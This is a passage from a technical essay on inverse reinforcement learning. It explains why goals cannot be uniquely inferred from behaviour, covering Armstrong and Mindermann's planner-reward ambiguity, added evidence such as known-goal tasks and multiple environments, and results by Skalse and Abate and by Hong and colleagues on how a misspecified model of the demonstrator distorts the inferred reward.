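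They identify three simple pairs that fit any policy π:

- a planner that always produces π, with a reward of zero for everything
- a greedy planner, which takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for doing what π does and 0 for anything else
- an anti-greedy planner, which takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with the negative of that reward function.

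The guest wants hot water, thinks hot is on the right and turns the lever that way. These pairs account for the turn without any reference to water. In the first, the guest wants nothing and turns the lever right regardless. In the second, they want to turn it right for its own sake. In the third, they hate turning it right and always do what they hate most. Rawat and Rust describe a similar construction for the exponential rule with β = 1. If the observer sets each action's reward to the logarithm of its observed probability, the model reproduces the behaviour perfectly without explaining it.

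The three pairs are simple because one can build them from any other explanation. Given the shortest program for a planner and reward function that fit the behaviour, a short instruction to apply the planner to the reward function produces π, and a few more instructions turn π into any of the pairs. If these steps add at most *c* bits, each pair is at most *c* bits longer than the simplest explanation.

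Reversing the signs gives another explanation. Let −p be the planner that treats every reward function as p would treat its negative. Then −p combined with −R produces the same policy as p combined with R. This version of the guest wants to avoid hot water and always does whatever they think is most likely to produce it. The two minus signs add very little complexity, so preferring simpler explanations barely helps to distinguish a person's goal from its opposite.

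A small difference in length can still matter. If each additional bit halves the prior probability, an explanation that is 10 bits longer starts out about 1,000 times less likely. But the proof only gives an upper bound on the difference, and doesn't show that the intended explanation is shorter.

The explanation that people would consider reasonable also has to be longer than the three pairs, or a preference for simplicity won't lead the observer to one of them. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it is longer but don't prove it.

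| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| Any reward function fits any policy | Proved |
| The three pairs are almost as simple as any explanation can be | Proved for languages in which the steps above are short |
| The opposite goal is about as simple as the intended one | Proved under the same condition |
| The intended explanation is more complex than the three pairs | Conjecture |

Their main argument for the conjecture is that a reasonable explanation has to describe mistakes in great detail. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much those people would pay for goods. A full account of a person would have to specify how strong this effect is for chocolate, wine and everything else. The three pairs need no such detail, because they describe someone who never makes a mistake or who makes the worst choice every time. People also disagree, between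 and within cultures, about what counts as a mistake, and some change their minds after hearing an argument. Finally, philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple way to extract goals from behaviour without finding one.

This shows that the intended explanation is complicated, but the three pairs are complicated too, since each has to contain everything the person would do. A program that contains more information also isn't always longer. The shortest program that prints the first million digits of √2 calculates √2, so it also determines the next million digits, yet it is far shorter than a list of the first million. Similarly, the shortest program that reproduces a person's behaviour might do so by representing their goals, beliefs and biases, in which case the intended explanation could be the simplest. Its opposite would still be about as simple, though, and it might not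 be clear from the program which parts were goals and which were sources of error.

The length of a program also depends on the language it is written in. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that one could design a language in which the intended explanation is the single character 0 and every other explanation is extremely long. Nobody has a settled definition of a reasonable language, so the argument has a gap. But this gap is little help to an observer who doesn't already know the intended explanation, because choosing a language that favours that explanation would require knowledge about people beyond the observed behaviour.

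Other measures of simplicity have a similar problem. If the measure includes running time as well as length, the planner that ignores the reward still counts as simple, because it only has to run the policy π. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude all three pairs, but Armstrong and Mindermann expect mixtures to take their place. For example, the person might want nothing in half of all situations and, in the other half, want to do exactly what they do.

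A broader objection is that the same reasoning would undermine physics. One can also split the history of the universe into laws and initial conditions in absurd ways, for example with a "law" that lists every event, and physicists still seem to do well by preferring simple theories. But physicists can test a theory by creating a situation that has not occurred before, while the observer in this argument already knows what the person would do in every situation. Observers can then disagree only about which parts of the person's behaviour are mistakes, and no prediction of behaviour depends on the answer. In the essay *preferences as an instinctive stance*, Armstrong similarly distinguishes predicting what people will do from working out their preferences in order to satisfy them.

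People nevertheless infer each other's goals all the time, and often agree about them. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational. They call these normative assumptions and argue that observation alone can't supply them. They are optimistic that a few, combined with enough data, could suffice.

### Models that allow only a few kinds of mistake

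The methods described earlier already make assumptions of this sort, because they don't search all possible planners. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe the impossibility result as applying when a learner infers the reward and the model of behaviour together, from a single stream of data, and prefers pairs that are jointly simple. It doesn't apply to a model in which only a few physical quantities can vary. The puck player may be wrong about the friction coefficient μ, but no value of μ makes the player indifferent to where the puck stops or makes them want to miss the target. The model therefore excludes the three simple pairs and the reversed one from the start.

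In the arrow-key example, suppose the observer assumes that the person knows which key is which but may misjudge how far each press moves the cursor. Enough left presses can now make the observer as certain as they like that the target is on the left, but its distance is still uncertain, for the same reason as with the puck.

If the goal is known, a model with a few parameters can be enough to identify a person's beliefs. *Who is More Bayesian* (2025) models how people weigh evidence when they choose between two answers. It treats the reward for a correct answer as known and shows that enough choices then determine all four of the model's parameters, including those that describe the person's beliefs. It adds that in practice, large random errors can make it hard to tell whether someone's beliefs are correct.

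Even if a model of the demonstrator's planning has few parameters, the observer may not be able to identify them when the reward is unknown. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) studies experts who share a reward function but have different discount factors, so the only unknown besides the reward is one number per expert. In a small test environment with two experts, for every pair of discount factors tried, some reward function reproduced the behaviour. About 40 percent of these reward functions generalised poorly to new tasks. With the full set of experts, only the true discount factors fitted the behaviour.

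The observer also can't tell from behaviour alone whether they have allowed for the right kind of mistake. If the person has mixed up the left and right arrow keys, an observer who considers only misjudged distances will become certain that a target on the right is on the left. The observer's model will predict every press as well as the correct explanation does, so the observer can't detect the error by checking how well the model fits.

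## Extra evidence that separates goal from skill

The observer in the arrow-key example could watch a thousand more presses without learning whether the person understands the keys. They would learn much more from a single press if they already knew which target the person was trying to reach.

### One press towards a known target

Suppose the observer asks the person to move the cursor left, and the person presses the left key. Someone who understands the keys does this with probability 0.9, and someone who has them reversed does it with probability 0.1. The chance that the person has the keys reversed therefore falls from 0.2 to

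0.2 × 0.1 / (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.9) = 0.027

When the person goes back to pursuing their own goal and pressing left, the observer's confidence in the left target can now rise to 97 percent, instead of stopping at 80. A second correct press on a known-goal task would raise the limit to 99.7 percent. If the person instead presses right when asked to go left, the chance that they have the keys reversed rises to 69 percent, and a long run of left presses then favours the target on the right.

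Like the Lunar Lander and tennis studies, this relies on the person having the goal the observer thinks they have. In those studies, the researchers also had to decide beforehand which kinds of mistake to look for. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) tried to learn the demonstrator's whole planner instead.

They represent the planner with a value iteration network, a neural network whose layers imitate the repeated updating of values in the Bellman equation. It takes a map and a reward function and produces a policy. Their first method uses known-goal tasks:

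1. Train the network on tasks with known rewards until its policies match the demonstrator's.
2. Keep the network fixed. For each new map, adjust the reward until the network's policy matches what the demonstrator did there.

The second method is not given any known goals and assumes that the demonstrator is close to optimal. It first trains the network to imitate simulated optimal agents, then uses the network to estimate the rewards, and finally adjusts the network and the rewards together.

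The tests used grids of 196 squares, seven of which carried a reward or penalty, and moves sometimes went sideways. Of the six kinds of simulated demonstrator, one was optimal, two gave too much weight to immediate rewards, one looked only a few steps ahead, one was overconfident that its moves would work and one was underconfident. Each also had a noisy version that followed the exponential rule. The score is the true reward that an optimal planner collects when it plans with the inferred reward, as a percentage of the maximum.

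| How the learner models the demonstrator | Average score |
|---|---|
| Planner learned from known-goal tasks | 89.5% |
| Planner learned together with the rewards, starting close to optimal | 86.4% |
| Assumes the exponential rule | 79.7% |
| Assumes perfect choices | 67.0% |
| Planner learned together with the rewards, with no starting assumption | 2.6% |

The version in the last row failed in the way one would expect from Armstrong and Mindermann's argument. It learned almost nothing useful about the goal, but with an optimal demonstrator it correctly predicted 72 percent of actions when the walls moved, compared with 64 percent for the version that started close to optimal.

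Known goals helped most with noisy demonstrators who gave too much weight to immediate rewards. For one of these, the known-goal method scored 98.5 percent, while a learner that assumed the exponential rule scored 77.3 percent. But for the four of the twelve demonstrators who had false beliefs about how reliably their moves would work, the known-goal method never beat the better of the two fixed assumptions. An observer wouldn't know in advance which assumption to choose, so the learned planner is still the safer option.

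The network also plans only approximately. With the optimal demonstrator, the known-goal method scored 86.9 percent, while a learner that planned exactly scored 98.1 percent. Shah and colleagues conclude that the loss from approximate planning outweighs the benefit of learning the biases. But exact planning scored only about 9 percent with two of the noisy demonstrators.

Even the modest gain required training the known-goal method on 7,000 complete policies, each specifying what the demonstrator would do on every square. A learner can also score well in these grids by finding the single best square, so a high score is weak evidence that it recovered the rest of the reward.

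### The same goal in different environments

If nobody can assign goals, the observer may still be able to watch someone pursue the same goal under different conditions. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, work out what this adds for a demonstrator who follows the exponential rule. In a single environment, potential shaping leaves one number v(s) undetermined for each state, and every reward of the following form explains the behaviour:

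R(s, a) = (1/β) log P(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) v(s′), summed over next states s′

If the person has the same reward in a second environment, the formula must give the same R there too, with that environment's own policy, dynamics and state values. This determines the reward, up to an added constant, unless some values v₁ and v₂ that vary from state to state satisfy

v₁(s) − γ₁ Σ T₁(s′ | s, a) v₁(s′) = v₂(s) − γ₂ Σ T₂(s′ | s, a) v₂(s′)

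for every state and action. If they do, the observer can change the reward in a way that affects behaviour in neither environment.

*Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) turns this condition into a test that a computer can run. The equations form a matrix with one row for each state-action pair and one column for each state's value in each environment. With *n* states and two environments, the reward is identifiable up to a constant if and only if the matrix has rank 2*n* − 1, meaning that it contains 2*n* − 1 independent equations.

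Environments can look different and still fail the test. Suppose someone looks after two plants and knows how each behaves. The first works as Ann thought, so watering has a small but lasting effect. The second works as Ben thought, so the effect is larger but lasts only a day. If a healthy day is worth 1, watering either plant is worth 0.4 more than skipping a day. A person who values a healthy day at 1 and doesn't mind watering therefore behaves exactly like one who values it at 2 but loses 0.4 each time they water. To distinguish them, the observer needs a third plant, for which watering raises the chance of health tomorrow by 25 percentage points and that chance doesn't depend on its health today. Watering this plant is worth 0.2 to the first person and nothing to the second.

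Rolland and colleagues point out that the test is also sensitive to errors in the estimated dynamics. If the observer estimates that being healthy today raises the first plant's chance of being healthy tomorrow by 74 percentage points instead of 75, the first two plants pass the test even though they can't be used to tell the two people apart.

Observing people in more environments doesn't reveal how much they value things they can't influence in any of them. Someone who works in a room without a thermostat may care a great deal about the temperature, but none of their choices can change it. That preference becomes relevant only when a robot takes control of the heating.

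Observing two people with the same reward but different discount factors can sometimes replace observing behavior in a second environment. The observer has to know both discount factors, which was not the case in the study of multiple planning horizons described earlier.

### Choosing which environments to show

Demonstrations take people's time, so it helps to choose informative environments. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) propose a method that first goes through each available environment in turn to get a rough estimate of the reward. It then identifies which parts of the reward are still uncertain and collects a demonstration in the environment where those parts would most affect behaviour.

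One test used 100 random mazes with three goals of different value. A version of the method that skipped the first phase did as well after 20 demonstrations as a learner that took the mazes in turn did after 100. The full method caught up with this version after about 60 demonstrations. In another test, the learners chose from ten very different environments and then faced 1,000 new ones. After 100 demonstrations, the worst loss in any new environment was 0.13 for the version without the first phase, 0.20 for the learner that took the environments in turn, and 0.24 for the one that used a single environment.

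The method often picked mazes where walls blocked every goal. The simulated demonstrator knew this and wandered at random, which showed that all the squares it could reach were worth the same. A person who hadn't noticed the walls would head for a goal, and the observer might conclude that the person liked the squares along the way.

All these studies of multiple environments have this problem, because, like Amin and Singh, they assume that the person understands each environment. Suppose the person looking after the plants values a healthy day at 1 and doesn't mind watering, but thinks that the third plant works like the second. They will water it as if watering were worth 0.4. If R is the value of a healthy day and *c* is the dislike of watering, an observer who knows how the plants really work gets

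0.4R − c = 0.4 from the first two plants

0.2R − c = 0.4 from the third

The only solution is R = 0 and c = −0.4, so the observer concludes the person enjoys watering and doesn't care whether the plants live. Because the environments pass the test, the observer will also think no other answer is possible.

Treating the person's beliefs as unknown doesn't solve this, because each new environment adds more unknown beliefs than observations. The observer could instead give the person a task with a known goal in each environment, or make only changes that the person is sure to notice and understand.

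### Restrictions that economists use

Economists usually can't choose the environments in which they observe people. They often remove potential shaping by assuming that they know the reward for one action in every state, such as zero for doing nothing. They can then work out the other rewards if they also know the person's beliefs, the discount factor and β.

Rawat and Rust warn that if the assumed values are wrong, the model can fit the behaviour perfectly and still make wrong predictions. Suppose an observer of Ann's plant sets the value of not watering to zero, whether the plant is healthy or wilted. This removes any benefit of a healthy plant, so the observer has to attribute the watering to a liking for watering worth 0.4. The model then predicts that the person would water a plastic plant just as often.

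The usual assumption about people's beliefs is "rational expectations", meaning that they match the real dynamics. An, Hu and Xiao (2018), in *Dynamic Decisions under Subjective Expectations*, show how to drop this assumption in some cases and infer both beliefs and rewards from choices. One of their methods uses the fact that people care less about future consequences as a deadline approaches.

For example, suppose a woman decides each year whether to work, and her household income is either low or high. In her last year before retirement, she has no later working years to consider. She works with probability 50 percent if her income is low and 80 percent if it is high. In the year before, with a low income, she works with probability 60 percent. If β is 1 and not working is worth 0 at either income, the value of entering the last year is log 2, or 0.69, with a low income and log 5, or 1.61,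 with a high one. The rise from 50 to 60 percent adds 0.41 to the log-odds of working, so

0.41 = 0.95 × (1.61 − 0.69) × the increase she expects in her chance of a high income

where 0.95 is the discount factor. She must believe that working raises her chance of a high income by 47 percentage points. But if not working is worth 1 more with a high income than with a low one, the same choices imply only 22 points. The inferred belief can therefore depend on what the observer assumes about the reward.

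If the observer doesn't see the final year, the method needs more data. With three income levels, it takes six consecutive years of choices. The observer must also know in advance what the person expects after at least one action in one state, and the person's beliefs must stay the same throughout.

When there is no deadline, An and colleagues use an additional variable whose changes the person predicts correctly. This variable may have no effect on the reward, or it may change the reward by the same amount at each step, such as from level 1 to level 2 and from level 2 to level 3. In the second case, subtracting the change in an action's log-odds over one step from the change over the other cancels the effects on the reward, and what remains comes from the person's expectations. The observer must already know everything the person believes about one of the actions.

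In simulations by An and colleagues, some people had false beliefs about how their situation would change. Assuming their beliefs were accurate made the estimates of three reward parameters wrong by 27, 40 and 22 percent, and increasing the sample from 300 to 2,500 people didn't help. The researchers also applied their method to American survey data on women aged 39 to 60. They estimated that women in low-income households were too optimistic about their income rising, while those in high-income households were too pessimistic about keeping theirs. The method used no direct measure of the women's expectations, so these estimates can't be checked against what the women actually believed. It also set the value of not working to zero at every income. The researchers acknowledge that this kind of assumption can bias predictions about new policies.

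### Asking people what they expect

Surveys can measure beliefs more directly. *Expectations Data in Structural Microeconomic Models* (Koşar and O'Dea, 2022) reviews economic models that use people's stated expectations. In one American survey, for example, respondents give the percent chance that they will live to be 75 or more.

The answer helps explain how much people save. Someone may save little because they care little about the future or don't expect to live long. Koşar and O'Dea's model multiplies the value of the next period by the person's patience and by their believed chance of survival. If someone's choices imply that this product is 0.6 and they put their chance of survival at 75 percent, their patience must be 0.8. An observer who used an official survival rate of 90 percent would infer 0.67 and underestimate their patience. An and colleagues cite a survey-based study that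 found that mistaken beliefs about survival led young people to save 30 percent too little.

Asking about one expectation may not be enough. Choukhmane and Earnest (2026) surveyed households about their expectations on ten topics, including inflation, employment and survival, and found that three factors accounted for 53 percent of the variation in their answers. In their model, the links between expectations usually weaken the effect of any single one on behaviour.

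People may also act on beliefs that differ from the ones they state, like the player who knows a game's physics but plans with a simplified version. And few people could say how much friction they expect when they push a puck.

A robot can also ask for another demonstration. Suppose a person shows a robot how to carry coffee past a laptop, and the distance to the laptop varies from one demonstration to the next. They may not mind how close the cup gets, or they may have been too busy keeping it upright to pay attention. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, describe this by giving each feature *i* of the task its own rationality parameter:

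P(ξ | θ, β) ∝ exp(Σ βᵢθᵢφᵢ(ξ)), summed over features

where φᵢ(ξ) measures feature *i* in demonstration ξ and θᵢ is its weight in the reward. If the product βᵢθᵢ is close to zero, the observer can't tell whether the person doesn't care (θᵢ = 0) or wasn't paying attention (βᵢ = 0).

In one method, a robot compares how much each feature varies across the demonstrations with how much it varies in simulations where an agent does or doesn't try to control it. The robot then names the features it is unsure about and asks the person to consider them in a few more demonstrations. When it learns the reward, it treats the new demonstrations as more reliable evidence about those features. In simulations and a study with a real robot arm, this method recovered rewards more accurately than asking about random features or collecting more demonstrations without guidance.

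The method assumes the person can control the feature once they think about it. If the joystick makes it hard to keep a steady distance from the laptop, the new demonstrations will vary too. The question may also make people more careful about the laptop than they would otherwise want to be.

### Watching people correct their mistakes

The person with the arrow keys never saw the cursor move. If they could see it, and everyone learned what the keys do after one press, their next press would be much more informative. After the first left press, the observer gives the left target a probability of 74 percent, as before. A second left press raises this to 96 percent, and a third to 99.6 percent. If the second press is right instead, the observer should be 76 percent confident that the target is on the right and that the first press was a mistake. The 80 percent limit disappears because people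 who wanted to go right but had mixed up the keys now behave differently from people who wanted to go left.

People often take longer to learn, but the direction in which they improve is still evidence of their goal. Suppose the puck player wants 10 metres and believes the friction coefficient is 0.1 when it is 0.2. After each push, their belief moves halfway towards the truth. The puck stops after 5 metres, then 7.5, 8.8 and 9.4. A player who wanted 5 metres and knew the friction would have stayed at 5. An observer who averages the four distances would infer a target of 7.7 metres, while one who models the learning can tell that the distances are approaching 10.

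This assumes the goal stays the same while the player's beliefs improve. A player who became more ambitious after each push could produce the same distances. Players may also stop correcting when the result is good enough, and the observer will then conclude that they wanted the result they settled for.

The observer can also try to track a belief as it changes, rather than measure it once with a known-goal task. In *Learning from a Bandit Learner*, Petriconi, Menet and Vernade (2026) imagine watching a friend play several slot machines without seeing the payouts. The observer knows that the friend's goal is to win as much as possible, and wants to infer how good the friend thinks each machine is.

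In the model, the friend plays machine *a* with probability

qₐ = F((μₐ − κ) / σₐ)

where μₐ is the average payout they expect, σₐ is their uncertainty about it, F is a known function that rises from 0 to 1, and κ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The uncertainty depends only on how often they have played each machine, so an observer who knows how uncertain they were at first and how much the payouts vary can calculate it. The observer can then run the formula backwards to find the difference between any two machines' expected payouts.

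This works only while the friend is still exploring. Suppose there are two machines, F is the normal distribution function and both uncertainties are 1. If the observer thinks the friend plays the first machine 71 percent of the time when the true figure is 70, the inferred difference in payouts is wrong by 0.06. If the observer thinks it is 99 percent when the true figure is 98, the inferred difference is wrong by about 0.54. The error is larger because, once the friend has nearly settled on a favourite, many different opinions of the other machine produce almost the same behaviour. Someone who learns quickly therefore gives the observer less time to find out what they believe.

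Petriconi and colleagues tested their method only on simulated learners. The method also needs a good estimate of the friend's choice probabilities in each round, which change as the friend learns. A single choice reveals little about these probabilities, so the observer may need to see several choices at each stage of learning.

### Judging finished outcomes

A person who can't push a puck accurately can still say whether they would rather have it stop at 5 metres or at 10. Comparing finished outcomes takes no motor skill and doesn't require knowing what the controls do. But the person has to notice the relevant differences, and the scale ambiguity remains. The outcomes must also be finished. People who compare planned routes or a robot's actions have to predict what will happen, so false beliefs can affect their answers, as they did for the participants who thought the ground was slippery.

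| Added evidence | What the observer has to assume | What it identifies |
|---|---|---|
| Known-goal tasks | The person pursues the assigned goal, and their beliefs and skill carry over to other tasks | Their beliefs or planner, which then help to identify other goals |
| Near-optimality | The person's planner is close to optimal | Often a useful estimate of the reward, but with no guarantee |
| The same goal in sufficiently different environments | β, the discount factors and the person's beliefs in each environment are known | The reward, up to an added constant |
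| An action of known value in every state | That value is right, and β, the discount factor and the person's beliefs are known | The rewards for the other actions |
| A deadline, or a variable with a simple effect on the reward | Beliefs stay fixed, and the observer already knows some of them | The other beliefs, and the rewards if the value of one action is also known |
| Stated expectations | People act on the beliefs they state | The beliefs the survey asks about |
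| Demonstrations that focus on one feature | The person can control the feature and responds to the question naturally | Whether they care about it |
| Corrections and practice | The goal stays the same while beliefs improve | The goal that the behaviour approaches |
| Choices during exploration | The goal and the approximate way of learning are known | Current beliefs about how good each option is |
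| Comparisons of finished outcomes | The person notices the relevant differences | The relative values of the outcomes, up to scale |

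## What a wrong model of the demonstrator costs

Even with extra evidence, a learner's model of someone's skill and beliefs will be slightly wrong. With the puck, this does limited harm, because a small error about how much friction the player expects causes an equally small error in the inferred distance. But researchers who have studied the general problem disagree about whether a small error in the model always leads to only a small error in the inferred goal. They measure errors differently and consider different sets of possible rewards.

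### Measuring an error in the goal

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, treat a model of the demonstrator as a function that turns a reward into a policy. Call the learner's model f and the person's real way of choosing g. If the person's reward is R, the learner observes the policy g(R) and finds a reward R′ for which f(R′) = g(R). The learner's model is robust to this misspecification, up to an error of ε, if

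- R′ is always within ε of R, whatever R is
- R′ would also be within ε of R if the model were right
- f can produce every policy that the person might follow.

The definition needs a way to measure the distance between two rewards. Comparing the numbers directly doesn't work, because doubling a reward changes every number but no decision. Meanwhile, a reward of 0.01 for hot water and a reward of 0.01 for cold water are numerically close but lead to opposite choices. Skalse and Abate use a distance called STARC instead:

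1. Remove everything from each reward that can't affect how it ranks policies, by replacing it with the smallest equivalent reward.
2. Rescale both results to length 1.
3. Take half the straight-line distance between them.

A distance of 0 means the two rewards rank all policies in the same order, and 1 means they rank them in opposite orders. A reward that makes all policies equally good is at a distance of 0.5 from every reward that doesn't. So a learner that can't guarantee a distance below 0.5 can't guarantee a better result than concluding that the person doesn't care about anything.

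### A wrong β

A wrong value of β causes no error on this measure, because it only changes the scale of the inferred reward. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, had already proved this for any pair of values, for people who plan as if they will never err and for the soft Bellman model.

The result assumes that the person has the same β in every situation. It doesn't help the household robot that learned about the water from a reliable guest and about the lamp from an unreliable one, and so got their relative importance wrong.

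The 2023 paper also shows that a learner can find the best policy even if the person doesn't follow the exponential rule. A learner that uses the Q-values of perfect play, as Ramachandran and Amir did, treats the person's most frequent action in each state as the best one. Its inferred reward therefore has the right optimal policies if the person takes the best action more often than any other and takes every action at least occasionally, however their mistakes are distributed among the other actions. A guest who has hot and cold reversed fails this condition, because their most frequent action is the wrong one. A learner that assumes perfect choices has no such guarantee, and Skalse and Abate found no equally simple condition for the soft Bellman model.

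A wrong β can still matter if the robot itself acts according to the exponential rule. Villin and colleagues consider a robot that uses the β it assumed for the person, so an error in the scale of the reward makes its choices too random or not random enough. They judge the robot by its reward plus the entropy bonus from the soft Bellman equation. If the robot knows the dynamics and the mismatch is small, the lasting loss is at most proportional to

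(person's β / assumed β − 1)²

This is 0.01 if the ratio is off by 10 percent and 0.04 if it is off by 20 percent. More demonstrations don't reduce the loss, but it stays small if the error in β is small.

### A wrong belief about the dynamics

The results for errors about the dynamics are much worse. Suppose a drinks machine occasionally gives a second drink for free. A person thinks this happens 1 percent of the time, and the observer knows that they think so. The person's reward might include a bonus of 99 for getting a free drink and a charge of 1 for not getting one. The person expects these to cancel out:

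0.01 × 99 − 0.99 × 1 = 0

They will therefore use the machine exactly as often as someone without this preference, and no amount of observation will reveal it. But if the machine really gives a free drink 2 percent of the time, the two terms are worth

0.02 × 99 − 0.98 × 1 = 1

A robot that knows the true probability should value each use of the machine at 1 more if the person has the hidden preference. If the bonus were 99,000 and the charge 1,000, the person would behave the same way, but each use would be worth 1,000 more. Because these amounts can be arbitrarily large, there is no upper limit to the value the observer might have missed.

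The same thing can happen when the person is right and the observer is wrong. If the person knows that the probability is 2 percent and the observer thinks it is 1 percent, the observer can add the bonus and charge to the inferred reward without worsening the fit. The robot will then overvalue the machine.

Skalse and Abate prove that this problem is general. If the dynamics the learner assumes differ at all from those the person plans with, even for a single action, the learner can't guarantee a distance below 0.5. This holds for any model in which people care only about the average reward of an action, including all the standard models.

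In one of their examples, the inferred reward can even be the opposite of the true one. A person moves around a grid that they believe is slippery, so that a step to the right is equally likely to go straight right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right. The average reward for that step is 1 if each movement earns 1, but also if moving straight right earns −1 and each diagonal earns 2. If movements to the left have the opposite values, both rewards lead to the same behaviour on slippery ground. On firm ground, where every step goes straight, someone with the first reward would go right and someone with the second would go left.

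An error in the discount factor has a similar effect, through potential shaping. In the house where a person walks from the hall to the lounge, suppose entering the kitchen gives a reward of 0.9*x* and leaving it gives −*x*. With γ = 0.9, the two rewards cancel out after discounting. With γ = 0.91, the kitchen route loses 0.01*x*, which for *x* = 1,000 is as much as the lounge is worth.

Skalse and Abate proved that small errors in the dynamics or the discount factor are not guaranteed to leave the ranking of policies roughly right. In 2023, before these proofs, they had expected that such errors would.

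These theorems also apply when the observer's model of the person is correct, as it was in the first version of the drinks example. The person's behaviour contained no information about the hidden preference, which mattered only because the machine didn't work the way the person thought it did.

They also prove that arbitrarily small changes in a person's behaviour can correspond to opposite rewards. This sounds as alarming as the previous result but matters less. For example, with β = 1, a guest who values hot water at 0.01 more than cold turns the lever left 50.25 percent of the time, and a guest with the opposite preference does so 49.75 percent of the time. STARC counts confusing the two as the largest possible error because it measures errors relative to how much the person cares, but the guest loses only 0.01 each time the mistake is made. Ruling out weak preferences doesn't remove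 the problem in theory, because a large reward can still consist almost entirely of terms that cancel out.

### Conditions that keep small errors small

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reach a more hopeful conclusion. They describe the reward by parameters θ and measure error in the inferred reward as the squared distance between the true and inferred θ. They measure error in the model of the person as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the person's action probabilities and the predicted ones.

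Their first result is still negative. For any set of recordings with continuous actions, they construct a person who behaves almost exactly as the learner expects but whose reward is very different from the inferred one. In their example, people choose a position between 0 and 1, and θ describes which end they prefer. The learner sees one choice, at 1, and infers that θ is about 1. Suppose that people with θ below 0.001 are a billion times more likely than expected to choose a position extremely close to the recorded one. If the range of these positions is a millionth of a billionth wide, these people still choose a position in that range less than once in a million times. The learner's model is therefore almost perfect, yet the recorded choice is hundreds of millions of times more probable for someone who prefers 0 than for someone who prefers 1.

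Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice because the person's quirk would have to match the particular recordings used. A new recording of the same person would almost never contain the misleading action.

They then show that the error is limited under two assumptions. First, a single θ must fit the person's behaviour best. Second, the logarithm of each action's probability must curve downwards as θ changes, at a rate of at least *c*, in both the true model and the learner's. This is called strong log-concavity. It means, roughly, that an action which becomes less attractive as θ increases can't become attractive again later. Under these assumptions,

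expected squared error in θ ≤ (2/c) × average divergence

where the average covers the states that the person visits. The bound is linear in the squared error, so to halve the guaranteed error in θ itself, the learner has to reduce the divergence to a quarter.

For false beliefs about the dynamics, the average divergence is at most 2nMΔ/(1 − γ)², where n is the number of actions, M is the largest reward and Δ measures the error in the assumed beliefs. With five actions, a largest reward of 3, γ = 0.98 and Δ = 0.01, the bound is 750. A model that gave a one-in-a-thousand chance to an action the person always took would have a divergence of only about 7. The bound shows that the divergence must vanish as the assumed beliefs become more accurate, but it gives little indication of how accurate they need to be.

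The experiments are more informative about that. In three small grids, the learner had to infer the value of a goal beyond lava, with a less valuable stopping place nearby. The simulated demonstrators either underestimated how often their steps would go astray or cared too little about later rewards. In a version of Lunar Lander, the learner had to infer the position of the landing pad from pilots who misjudged the power of the engines or hadn't finished learning to fly. In all these tests, the error in the inferred reward grew steadily with the divergence and didn't jump when the divergence was small.

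Hong and colleagues also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander and trained a program to imitate them. Like the people, the program tended to crash before moving far enough sideways. The researchers then gave the learner a series of models that mixed a near-optimal pilot with this program. The learner inferred the landing position more accurately as the program's share of the mix increased.

This is encouraging, but each mixture moved the model directly towards the correct one. A real attempt to improve a model might correct one mistake and leave another that the first had been hiding. Every test also required the learner to infer only one number.

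### Which result is closer to practice

Skalse and Abate object that Hong and colleagues measure errors by the distance between parameters, which may have little to do with how the rewards rank policies. The objection is weaker for the experiments, where the parameter had a clear meaning. For example, an error of a tenth of the screen in the position of a landing pad is small.

Their other objections are more important. They point out that several rewards usually fit the same behaviour, and that Hong and colleagues leave open whether log-concavity is common in practice. Strong log-concavity implies that different values of θ produce different behaviour. If two values produced the same behaviour, strong log-concavity would make every action more probable at the value halfway between them, and the probabilities would add up to more than 1. The assumption therefore rules out preferences like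 the hidden bonus.

The assumption is also very restrictive as stated, because it has to hold in every state separately. In a state with only two actions, behaviour provides one independent probability, so the reward can have only one unknown parameter. The proof uses the assumption only for the recordings as a whole, and Hong and colleagues expect a weaker condition to be enough. But no such condition can allow hidden terms, since those don't affect behaviour.

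The two papers therefore don't contradict each other. Whether a small error stays small depends largely on which rewards the learner considers. With the drinks machine, the learner could restrict the rewards in several ways:

- **By size.** If the bonus can't exceed 10, the matching charge is about 0.1, and together they are worth only about 0.1 per use at the true probability. That can't reverse a preference worth 1.
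- **By excluding results.** If the reward depends only on the current state and action, it can't include a bonus for a free drink. But it can pay the person 0.009*x* for using the machine and charge them *x* for whatever they do after getting a free drink. With γ = 0.9, the person expects these to cancel out, but at the true probability they lose 0.009*x* per use.
- **By excluding actions too.** If the reward depends only on the state, the learner can no longer attach the compensating payment to using the machine, so this hidden term disappears as well.

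Each restriction helps only if the person's real reward satisfies it. In a single environment, we can replace the rewards for an action's possible results with their average without losing anything. Skalse and Abate explain that this no longer works when the dynamics vary, because the average changes with them. A reward that depends only on states can't describe someone who dislikes effort. Some restrictions help only because they make the error irrelevant. Skalse and Abate note that an error in the discount factor does no harm if only a single transition earns a reward, but then the discount factor doesn't affect which policy is best.

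A robot that uses a carefully chosen model of the person to infer a destination or a few weights is closer to the situation Hong and colleagues describe, while a neural network that can give any reward to any transition is closer to Skalse and Abate's. The network may still do well in practice if its training favours small, simple rewards, because such training discourages a bonus of 99,000. Real preferences are also unlikely to cancel out so exactly.

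Rare outcomes can lead to wrong inferences even without such a coincidence. Suppose someone will pay up to $1 to avoid what they think is a 1 percent risk of an accident, so the accident would cost them $100. An observer who assumes this person believes the risk is 2 percent will infer a cost of $50, so an error of one percentage point halves the inferred cost.

These problems may go unnoticed. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) points out that the reward fitted under a wrong model is still well defined but may not be the person's own.

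### Treating a bias as noise

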